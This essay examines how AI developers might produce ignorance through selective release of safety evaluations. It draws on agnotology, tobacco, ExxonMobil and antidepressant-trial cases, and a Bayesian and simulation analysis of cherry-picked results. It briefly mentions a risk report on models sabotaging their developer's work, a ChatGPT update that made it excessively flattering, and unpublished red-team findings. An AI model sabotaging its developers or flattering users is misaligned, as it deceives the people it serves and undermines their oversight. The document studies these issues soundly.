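# Agnotology and AI Developers' Safety Publications: Selective Release, Doubt and False Confidence

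## What is agnotology, and what do AI developers publish about safety?

Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions produce and maintain ignorance, through neglect, selection or deliberate effort. Historians of science built much of the field on the tobacco industry's records, and other scholars have since applied it to climate science, drug trials and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

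A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Before releasing a model, its staff run many safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards hold. They then choose which results to publish. Suppose they run forty tests and publish twenty-five. Each published figure may be accurate, but outsiders usually have no way to learn that there were forty tests. If the other fifteen are missing for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a broken or duplicate test, readers lose only some detail, but if they are missing because of what they showed, readers get a picture of the model that is skewed in one direction. Selective release means that what a safety result shows affects whether the developer publishes it.

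### Proctor's three kinds of ignorance

The word "agnotology" comes from the historian Robert Proctor, and Proctor and Schiebinger's essay collection *Agnotology* (2008) brought it into wider use. In the opening chapter, Proctor remarks that philosophers have a whole field for studying knowledge but hardly a word for the study of ignorance. He then divides ignorance into three kinds, though he admits the division is somewhat arbitrary.

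Some ignorance is a native state, in which nobody has found the answer yet. The origin of life is an example. Scientists value this kind of ignorance because it helps them decide what to study next.

Ignorance can also come from selective attention. When researchers focus on one subject, they neglect others, and what they neglect may be lost for good. Proctor borrows his example from the historian Londa Schiebinger, the book's other editor. Europeans brought home potatoes and quinine from the colonies, but not the knowledge of plants that women there used to prevent or end pregnancies. European governments wanted larger populations and had no use for that knowledge. Proctor thinks it quite possible that no one ever decided to ignore it, and adds that once something has become unknown, it can often stay unknown without further effort.

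Finally, ignorance can be a strategy, as when cigarette makers worked for decades to persuade smokers that nobody had proved smoking was hazardous. This kind of ignorance made the field famous, but Proctor also includes trade secrets and military classification in it, and he does not regard all ignorance as bad. Courts, for example, deliberately keep juries ignorant of certain facts that could bias them. Similarly, a developer that withholds the details of a biological-weapons test because they would help someone build a weapon is deliberately producing ignorance, and may be right to do so.

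A gap in a developer's safety documents could belong to any of these kinds. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to build the test. Perhaps the safety team focused on hacking and pathogens, and nobody thought to examine how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely user. Or perhaps someone ran the test, disliked the result and left it out. The first case calls for more research, the second for a wider research agenda and the third for disclosure, but readers can't tell from the gap alone which case they are looking at.

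### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it to. *Scientific ignorance* (Fernández Pinto, 2019) describes a habit that psychologists call asymmetric attention, in which scientists double-check results that surprise them but accept the ones they expected. For example, an engineer who expects a model to be safe may respond to an alarming score by looking for a bug in the test. Since most tests have bugs, she often finds one and drops the result. She doesn't check reassuring scores in the same way, though the tests behind them may be just as buggy. After some rounds of this, the remaining results lean towards safety without anyone having lied or shaded the truth.

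Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a case fully counts as agnotology. In *Agnotological Challenges*, Carrier (2017) sets motives aside and looks for a mismatch between the conclusions a study's design can support and those researchers draw or hint at, which he calls "false advertising". Suppose a developer gives its model a multiple-choice quiz on virology, then announces that the model gives no real help to a person trying to make a pathogen. The quiz measures what the model can recall, while the announcement is about what someone could achieve by using the model for several weeks. Carrier can identify this ploy without knowing the developer's motives.

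Carrier's test is attractive, but it judges one study at a time, and selective release may leave nothing wrong with any single study. In a dialogue with fellow historian Galison in *Agnotology in Action*, Proctor says that the bias in industry-funded research is invisible in any one paper and appears only in the aggregate. The test could instead be applied to the whole set of published results. A company that publishes only good news would report good news whatever the model was like, so the set supports no conclusion about safety, and presenting it as if it did is false advertising on a larger scale. But an outsider can apply the test this way only after learning how the company chose what to publish, which outsiders do not know.

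Fernández Pinto takes a middle position. She separates sources of ignorance that no scientist can avoid, such as having to choose a topic, from deliberate ones, of which fraud is the clearest. She then argues that biased methods fit neither category. Where an alternative treatment already exists, about a third of late-stage drug trials still compare the new drug only with a placebo, which makes the drug look better than a fair comparison might. A researcher who designs such a trial may be rigging it, or may be doing what everyone in the field does. She tells the difference by asking whether a practice could conceivably become standard. Among 72 reports of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, 28 gave no figures for that result, and she infers that this was deliberate because such an omission could not conceivably become standard practice. The inference is weaker for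 AI safety testing, which still has little standard practice.

In an earlier paper, *To Know or Better Not to*, Fernández Pinto emphasizes the purpose of a practice rather than what an individual scientist is thinking. Recruiting eminent researchers and stressing uncertainty are ordinary parts of science, but on her account they begin to generate ignorance when commercial aims replace the aim of finding things out. Girel (2023), in *What Exactly is Presupposed by Agnotology*, goes further, arguing that any account of strategic ignorance must include intentions. He thinks philosophers have so far described strategic ignorance inaccurately.

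De Melo-Martín (2023) disagrees in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, arguing that bad faith is a poor test. Motives are hard to discover, and people with bad ones hide them. A large research project has many participants, so it is unclear whose motives should count. Research commissioned for bad reasons can still be sound. Historians did eventually prove bad faith in some cases, such as tobacco, but only long after the damage was done. She grants that motives matter to moral blame, and that even an unreliable sign may be good enough for deciding which research to examine more closely, though not for deciding what to suppress.

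For safety publications, her argument seems decisive on the practical point. One could in principle establish from records or statistical patterns whether a company's choice of what to publish depends on the results, since this is a fact about its procedures. The company's motive is a separate question that bears on culpability, but a reader who misjudges a model's dangers is equally wrong whatever the motive.

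### Manufactured doubt and false confidence

Manufactured doubt is deliberately produced uncertainty about a harm, beyond what the full evidence supports. False confidence is belief in a product's safety that is stronger than the full evidence supports, whether or not anyone intended to create it. The two are easy to confuse because both leave people less worried than they should be.

Prescription opioids show the difference. De Melo-Martín recounts how American drug makers, from the 1990s, paid for publications and talks by physicians and influenced clinical guidelines, which helped form a medical consensus that understated the risk of addiction. Doctors who shared the consensus thought the question was settled. If the companies had copied the cigarette makers instead, they would have acknowledged that some researchers were worried but insisted that the evidence was not yet in. Carrier's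 chapter *Agnotological Challenges* (2020) describes this tactic, in which critics set the threshold for accepting an unwelcome claim so high that scientists can never reach it. Doctors faced with that tactic would at least have known there was a dispute and could have read about it, whereas doctors with false confidence had no reason to look.

False confidence can arise even when the research is sound or the product is safe. De Melo-Martín notes that sound research can help keep people ignorant if it draws attention away from something else. Fernández Pinto uses what epistemologists call the standard view, on which ignorance is the absence of knowledge and so includes true but unjustified beliefs. (A rival view counts only the absence of true belief.) On the standard view, people who trust a model because they have seen a flattering selection of its test results are ignorant of its safety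 even if the model happens to be safe. Their belief is true by luck, and they will extend the same trust to the next model.

### What developers publish

AI developers publish several kinds of safety document, and each gives them different opportunities to be selective. The most familiar is the system card, which some companies call a model card or model report. The developer publishes it with a new model, describing its safety evaluations and explaining why it considers release acceptable. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is more like a policy. The developer uses it to name the dangers it will test for, the level of capability at which it will add protections, and what those protections will be.

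| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Is it voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer; outside testers sometimes supply a part | Usually no one with power to demand changes | Largely, though some laws now require a basic report |
| Safety framework | The developer | Mainly the developer's own staff and board | For small developers; some laws now bind the largest |
| Risk report | The developer | Sometimes an outside reviewer, whom the developer invites | Mostly |
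| Incident report | The developer, occasionally an outside investigator | Varies from case to case | Publication mostly is; some laws require a report to the authorities |
| Research paper | The developer's researchers, often with academics | Peer reviewers, if the authors submit it to a journal or conference | Yes |

Risk reports are the newest of these. A system card consists largely of test results, whereas in a risk report the developer uses tests and everything else it knows to make a case for how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic published one in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review it. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI explained how an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

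The laws in the last column are recent. California has required safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. They generally let developers decide which tests to run and how much detail to give.

Outside checking is less complete than the table may suggest. A third-party evaluation is a test by a body other than the developer, such as METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute. These bodies typically get access to a model for a limited time before release, on terms negotiated with the developer, and the developer often summarises their findings in its own system card. Peer reviewers are independent, but they assess the submitted paper, not the experiments that the company decided not to write up.

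Omissions are also easier to notice in some documents than in others. Everyone notices when a major model appears without a system card, and a careful reader can notice when a card lacks a test that the company's own framework promised. But no one outside the company notices when a research paper goes unpublished, because they weren't expecting it, or when the company doesn't report an incident that only its staff witnessed. So outsiders are least likely to detect the absence of the documents that developers are most free to withhold.

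### Nelson's "algorithmic agnotology"

Alondra Nelson has done more than any other scholar to bring Proctor's idea to AI. She is at the Institute for Advanced Study and is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She lectured on "algorithmic agnotology" at the University of Washington in April 2025, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and at Harvard in April 2026.

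The earlier version of her claim appears in the announcement of the Washington lecture, Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025). She argues that technology companies create gaps between what they know and what the public knows by using needlessly obscure technical language, practising "selective transparency", and presenting AI's limitations as mysterious when they are systemic. The university's account of the lecture, Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025), reports that she likened AI companies to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which tried to sow doubt.

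In her abstract for the Harvard lecture, in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), Nelson makes her point about mystery more precise by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which more research could remove, from stochastic uncertainty, which nothing could. She argues that AI companies blur the two, so that a decision not to find out, or not to tell, looks like a fact about the technology. For example, no one can say for certain whether a chatbot will comply with a given dangerous request on a given occasion, because the software chooses its words partly at random. But anyone with access can estimate how often it complies by sending the request ten thousand times and counting. A company that responds to a question about that rate by saying that any single answer is unpredictable is blurring the two kinds of uncertainty in the way Nelson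 describes.

Nelson (2026) makes a related argument in print, in *Field Theory*, without using the word agnotology. She calls opacity "not merely a technical condition but a political and economic strategy", arguing that commercial incentives make it profitable. In the same passage, however, she says that companies deploy systems which are "not fully understood". This is a serious but different charge, because a developer cannot conceal what it has never found out. Some of the ignorance she describes must therefore be Proctor's native kind, which the companies have found it convenient to leave unresolved.

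It is not entirely clear how far her claim extends to unpublished safety tests. A listener's post on the forum LessWrong, *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message*, connects her talk with red-team findings (the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that companies keep to themselves, and with system cards published only on launch day, too late for public scrutiny before release. These examples may be the listener's own. They fit under "selective transparency", but Nelson emphasizes companies' claims of unknowability, and a company can withhold a bad result without making any such claim.

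Her thesis is also about strategy, so it raises the same difficulty over intent. Her evidence comes from company statements, media coverage and the scholarly literature. These sources can establish how companies talk about uncertainty, and perhaps that they talk about it misleadingly, but not what the companies knew at the time. Historians could establish what the tobacco companies knew, as Proctor tells Galison, because they had the industry's own secret documents.

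## How did tobacco, fossil-fuel and drug companies mislead with science, and how was it shown?

In the best-known cases of manufactured ignorance, cigarette makers, oil companies and drug companies misled people mostly by choosing which questions to fund, which results to publish and what to tell the public about them. Honest scientists did much of the research. Critics suspected the companies of misleading people for years, but could prove it only once they had records that the companies had not written for the public.

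### What the cigarette makers did

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies had confirmed the link by the early 1950s. In December 1953 the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies met in New York with John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* summarizes his advice that the companies would gain more by supporting science than by shunning it. In 1954 the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

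One of the committee's first acts was to send a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Its staff had collected statements from scientists who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Some respected researchers did have doubts then, so the committee did not need to invent any. But a doctor who read little else on the subject would not have known how many researchers the evidence had already convinced. This is selective sharing, or promoting only the favourable part of other people's independent research. Philosophers have since modelled it mathematically.

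The tobacco companies also had an answer to each type of unwelcome evidence. Proctor, in his chapter in Proctor and Schiebinger, describes how they dismissed studies of smokers as "mere statistics" and autopsies as anecdotes. They called for laboratory proof, knowing it would be hard to get, because small animals don't develop cancer from breathing smoke and don't live for the decades the disease takes to develop in people. When researchers produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the shaved backs of mice, the companies conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens", which left deliberately giving people cancer as the only experiment that could have satisfied them.

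Proctor thinks the tobacco companies wanted to keep the dangers of cigarettes in doubt for as long as possible, because this kept smokers smoking and legislators hesitant. Company lawyers later used that doubt in court, arguing that the danger had never been proved and so the companies had had nothing to warn smokers about. They also argued that everybody had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

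Most of the money went to research that had little to do with cigarettes. In *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, an excerpt from his dialogue with Galison mentioned earlier, Proctor says the companies put $450 million into the Council for Tobacco Research between 1954 and the 1990s. The council supported more than 7,000 papers, many on virology, genetics or immunology, and others on other possible causes of disease, such as radon and carpet fumes. Scientists who had taken its money went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes.

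The council generally let these scientists publish whatever they found. This carried little risk, because it had picked subjects that were unlikely to produce evidence against cigarettes. Proctor compares the scientists to miners whose paymaster sends them to dig where he knows there is no gold, then announces that they found none. A few did find evidence against cigarettes, which Proctor calls "leakage". But good research on other subjects usually helped the companies, which could point to their spending as a sign of open-mindedness and fill the scientific literature with causes of illness other than smoking.

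### The evidence against them: internal papers and a count of reviews

The evidence for all this came from the companies' own files, which whistleblowers leaked and courts forced the companies to release. Nobody could have established it from the 7,000 papers, most of which were respectable. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, researchers published the first study of these files in 1995. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps a digital library of them, as *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* notes.

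Researchers learned from the files that the companies had known that cigarettes caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive. They also learned how the companies saw the purpose of their science. Someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product," and company insiders called the Council for Tobacco Research a "front", a "shield" and "a successful defensive operation".

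Internal papers are especially valuable as evidence of purpose because the same public act can have an innocent or a cynical motive. For instance, cigarette makers in several countries agreed to voluntary limits on their marketing, which might have been a sincere concession. But a 1989 planning document for a major British-based company shows that the industry knew such agreements were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding laws and win credibility with governments.

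A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, and a 2006 court ruling forbade American tobacco companies to recreate them in any form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

However, the files are a poor guide to how much the industry had biased the scientific literature, because a company can plan to sow doubt and fail. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the bias for one topic in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). A review article summarises the existing research on a question, and doctors and officials often read reviews instead of the original studies. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 and recorded whether each concluded that passive smoking was harmful and which authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

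Thirty-one of the reviews had authors with such ties, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The odds of reaching that conclusion were therefore about 94 times as high for the industry-linked reviews (29 to 2, against 10 to 65). After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, the odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two industry-linked reviews reached a different conclusion, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

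Once Barnes and Bero had accounted for industry ties, none of the other factors, including quality, predicted a review's conclusion. A careful reader therefore could not have identified the industry's reviews by looking for poor work. The results don't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have found scientists who already thought passive smoking was harmless and helped them publish more. Either way, an official who read many of these reviews would have thought that experts were far more divided than they were.

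### What ExxonMobil told different audiences

An important difference between the oil and tobacco cases is that the oil companies' scientists published much of what they knew. Exxon's researchers were warning their managers about global warming by 1977. In a 1982 internal briefing, they estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could raise average temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1°C, although they thought nobody could yet detect the warming with certainty. They published similar findings in scientific journals, and the company's main climate scientist contributed to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

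Mobil, which became ExxonMobil after its 1999 merger with Exxon, gave newspaper readers a different message. It regularly bought space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for "advertorials", advertisements in the style of an editorial. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate emission limits in Kyoto, Mobil argued in one that climate science was "too uncertain" to justify a plan that might damage economies. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran another, titled "Unsettled Science", with a temperature graph based on the work of the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin. The data were genuine, but they came from a single region of the Atlantic, the Sargasso Sea, and had no bearing on whether people were warming the planet. Keigwin called the company's use of them "very misleading".

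This was deliberate policy, at least at Exxon. In a 1988 internal memo, the company set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

In 2015 journalists published some of Exxon's internal papers and accused the company of hiding what it knew about climate change. ExxonMobil replied that the journalists had cherry-picked their quotations. It released a set of documents, listed more than 50 journal articles by its scientists, and invited the public to read everything and decide. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They gathered 187 documents, including those the company had offered in its defence, and sorted them by how easily the public could obtain them. They then judged whether each one acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused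 or cast doubt on it.

Such judgements are partly subjective, so while one researcher coded every document, both separately coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall verdict in 89% of cases. In documents up to 1990 they excused any doubt that the world was warming, and in documents up to 1995 any doubt that people were responsible, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years.

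| Type of document | Number | Taking a position | Of those, acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials in *The New York Times* | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes also found that 24 other documents, but none of the advertorials, mentioned stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that the company might never be able to sell if governments restricted emissions.

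The figure for internal documents is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of them date from before 1990 and the allowance for reasonable doubt therefore makes a big difference. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 mix acknowledgement with doubt and 4 express doubt alone. The company's scientists expected warming and said plainly what they were unsure of, much as scientists elsewhere did, so the files do not reveal a secret certainty that the company denied in public. But the company passed on only the uncertainty to newspaper readers. The contrast between the journal articles and the advertorials is stronger evidence, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s they appeared in the same years and contradicted each other.

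ExxonMobil also objected that, before the merger, the advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal papers were largely Exxon's. If one company knew about the warming and the other doubted it, neither had necessarily misled anyone. Supran and Oreskes answered in a 2020 addendum, after searching a newspaper archive for advertorials they had missed. They reported that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research while running advertorials that disputed it, that Exxon had also promoted doubt in public, and that the merged company continued to do so. In the larger collection, 28 of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position expressed doubt, or 72%, compared with 81% in the original study. After 2004 the company mostly stopped disputing the science in its advertorials and wrote instead about the "risk" of climate change, without explicitly saying that people were causing it.

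### Scoring the company's own forecasts

Coding documents for doubt shows what a company was willing to say, but not how much its scientists understood. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured that understanding in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) by comparing temperature forecasts in some of the company's papers with the temperatures later observed.

The team found 16 forecasts in 12 documents, seven of them internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five of them journal papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists made 12 of the forecasts with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and copied the other four from outside researchers. The team compared each forecast with temperatures recorded up to 2019 and counted it as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference.

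On a simple comparison of warming per decade, 10 of the 16 forecasts were accurate, and four of the six misses predicted too little warming. Some forecasts were wrong only because the scientists misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit, which is an error in economics rather than climate science. When the team adjusted for this, 12 of the 16 were accurate. Several of the forecasts were high, low and middle versions of a single graph. When the team counted each graph or table once, 10 out of 12 were accurate on the simple comparison. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate.

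They also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent scientists predicted 0.19°C.

Exxon's managers could not have known in 1982 that their forecasts would come true, and a forecast with wide error bars is more likely to be judged accurate than one with narrow bars. It is more damaging to compare Exxon's public statements with what other scientists thought and how uncertain the company's own scientists said they were. Exxon's scientists put the margin of error on their forecasts at around 21%, close to the 16% that independent researchers gave, and never suggested that there might be no human-caused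 warming. They also predicted that the warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such forecasts as based on "completely unproven climate models", and in 2004 the company was still claiming that scientific uncertainty made it impossible to measure the human contribution.

### What happened to the disappointing drug trials

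Antidepressant makers ran many trials and misled doctors about the results. They left most of the disappointing trials unpublished or published them as if the drug had worked.

An American law made the proof possible. A company that wants to sell a new drug must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. It must specify in advance how it will judge success, and then report the result on that basis. The FDA's files therefore contain a list of trials that companies had to submit before they knew the results.

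For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. Turner had once been a reviewer at the agency. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched the medical literature for an article matching each trial, using details such as the dose, the number of patients and the lead investigator's name. If they found none, they contacted the manufacturer and eventually sent a certified letter asking whether it had published the results.

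| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 5 | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| **All trials** | **48** | **3** | **23** | **74** |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) appeared successful. According to the FDA, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had succeeded.

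This gap had two causes, which can be separated using the table. If the journals had only left out the 23 missing trials and reported the rest accurately, doctors would have seen 37 successes out of 51, or 73%. The remaining rise, from 73% to 94%, came from the 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Each highlighted a favourable result on a measure other than the one the company had told the FDA it would use. Nine omitted the original measure altogether, and the other two gave it less prominence. A trial of a useless drug can easily produce one good-looking result if the researchers measure enough things, which is why the FDA asks companies to choose the measure in advance.

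The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size for each trial, which is the difference in results between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published benefit was about a third too large. For individual drugs, it was between 11% and 69% too large. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when the team combined their trials.

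Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the manufacturers had failed to submit the disappointing trials or journal editors had rejected them as uninteresting. The team also left out articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted a few published trials as unpublished. Neither problem affects the main finding that a trial's result strongly influenced what doctors could read about it.

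### Whether drug companies have improved

To check for progress, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were again positive, and all 15 of these appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) appeared openly as failures, compared with 11% of the unsuccessful trials of the older drugs. (The 11% comes from a slight recount, 4 trials out of 37. The 2008 figures give 3 out of 36, or 8%.) The exaggeration in effect size fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

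The improvement was uneven across drugs, which the averages don't show. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and the team found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. With only four drugs in the sample, one company's reporting practices can greatly change the overall figure.

Between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require public registration of trials, and Congress made it law. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement. But they also note that antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and much bad publicity over missing trials, and might have changed their practices without any new rules.

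### Setting a private record against a public one

In all these cases, investigators compared what a company had told the public with a fuller record made for lawyers, managers or a regulator. The public record alone was not enough. A standard check for missing studies is the funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its size. The graph usually looks lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports no obvious lopsidedness in the funnel plots for published trials of the 12 older antidepressants, even though almost a third of the trials were missing.

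Barnes and Bero are a partial exception, since they worked from published reviews. They could compare the industry's reviews with independent ones because many scientists without industry ties had reviewed the same evidence. Their approach fails when only the company can study the question.

The FDA's files contain a nearly complete list of trials, so Turner and colleagues could use them to calculate how much the journals exaggerated, but they contain no evidence about anyone's motives. The tobacco papers are full of evidence about motive, but no one could use them to work out what fraction of unfavourable studies the companies suppressed.

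The ExxonMobil collection is limited to papers that became public. Nobody outside the company knows how many others exist or what is in them, so the 80% figure describes only the available documents, not everything its staff wrote. Supran and Oreskes reduced this problem by including everything the company had put forward in its defence. The problem affects the forecasts less, because if managers received an accurate forecast in 1982, other papers in the company's files would not change that.

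Such records took a long time to obtain. Four decades passed between the meeting in New York and the first published research on the tobacco papers, and nearly as long between Exxon's first internal warnings and the newspaper reports of 2015. The drug trials are in some ways the most discouraging example, because a government agency had the full results all along. Its reviewers knew which trials had failed, while doctors read journals in which nearly every trial had succeeded. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team had to rely on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests, and match them to journal articles one by one.

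An AI developer's closest equivalent to the FDA's files would be a list of every safety evaluation its staff planned, written before they saw the results, along with the result of each one. Internal emails about what to leave out of a system card would be closer to the tobacco companies' internal documents.

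## How can a set of true results mislead a careful reader?

A reader who doesn't know which tests a developer ran can weigh every published result correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Ten passes and four missing failures

Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 70% of the time. For either kind of model, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing another. A reader initially thinks a developer's model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer then publishes ten test results, all passes.

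The probability of passing ten tests in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, for a safe model and 0.70¹⁰, or about 0.028, for an unsafe one. Ten passes are therefore about 21 times as likely from a safe model. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the reader multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Even odds become about 21 to 1, or about 95% confidence that the model is safe.

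Now suppose the developer ran 14 tests and left out four failures. A safe model fails a test 5% of the time and an unsafe one 30%, so a failure is six times as likely from an unsafe model. Each failure therefore divides the odds that the model is safe by six, and four divide them by 6⁴, or 1,296. The odds fall from 21 to 1 in favour of safety to about 61 to 1 against, which is a probability of about 1.6% that the model is safe.

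| Failures left out | Tests run | Probability of safety on the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95% |
| 1 | 11 | 78% |
| 2 | 12 | 37% |
| 3 | 13 | 9% |
| 4 | 14 | 1.6% |

The published results are the same in every row, and all of them are true. The reader did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the ten published tests were the only ones run.

The number of tests matters as much as the results. If a developer keeps testing until it has ten passes and publishes only those, a reader who started at even odds that the model is safe should stay there, because any model would eventually pass ten. The evidence is in the number of tests the developer needed, which would average between 10 and 11 for a safe model and about 14 for an unsafe one.

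Real tests are rarely independent. If four similar tests fail because of the same weakness, those failures should count for less than they do here, and so should ten passes on similar tests. Leaving out the failures then changes the reader's view by less, but still in the same direction.

The LessWrong essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives a similar example. A coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but nobody knows which. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she chose those three flips before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if she reports every head and leaves out the tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

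Researchers who rely on statistical significance face the same problem. They commonly call a result significant if luck alone would produce a result at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. But *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives the chance of at least one false success across N datasets as 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴺ, which is 51% for 14 datasets.

Asking for more published results doesn't solve this. Suppose a company tries a worthless safeguard on 100 datasets and publishes the best 40. If the scores vary only by chance and follow a bell curve, the average of those 40 will typically be nearly four times the threshold for statistical significance. A reader might wrongly conclude that the safeguard works, and be more convinced by 40 datasets than by one.

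### A simulation with scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

So far the reader has had only one source. In practice, readers can also listen to independent researchers, who might correct a false impression. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers of science Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used a computer simulation based on the tobacco industry's methods to find out when that happens.

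The scientists in the simulation choose between two options, such as an old treatment, A, and a new one, B. They all know that A works half the time. B works, say, 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better.

In every round, scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times, say ten. Those who favour A use A and learn nothing new about B from doing so. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. With these success rates, each success for B multiplies the odds that B is better by 11/9 (0.55/0.45), and each failure divides them by the same amount. The rounds continue until all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better or all of them favour A.

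Weatherall and colleagues then added policymakers, who run no experiments and influence nobody. They begin sceptical of B, with a degree of belief below 50%. Each listens to some of the scientists and updates on those scientists' reports, as the scientists themselves do.

The last character is a propagandist, who can see every scientist's results and talk to every policymaker. The propagandist wants the policymakers to prefer A, but never falsifies a result. Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, and recorded what the policymakers believed once the scientists had correctly agreed on B.

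### Passing on other people's results

In the first version, selective sharing, the propagandist passes on only genuine studies in which B did badly. Even though B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will by chance find more failures than successes.

This often reversed what policymakers believed, even though no scientist had done poor work or held anything back. Under many settings, policymakers became almost certain that A was better, while the scientists they were listening to became almost certain that B was. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

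Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war, and we can calculate the strength of each side for one of their main settings, with 20 scientists and ten patients per study. Once all the scientists are testing B, the average study has one more success than failures. But in each round, about five of the 20 studies go against B, with an average of three more failures than successes. The propagandist passes on these studies, which together give the policymaker nearly 16 more failures than successes per round. Each scientist the policymaker listens to offsets this by an average of one success. The policymaker would have to listen to 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

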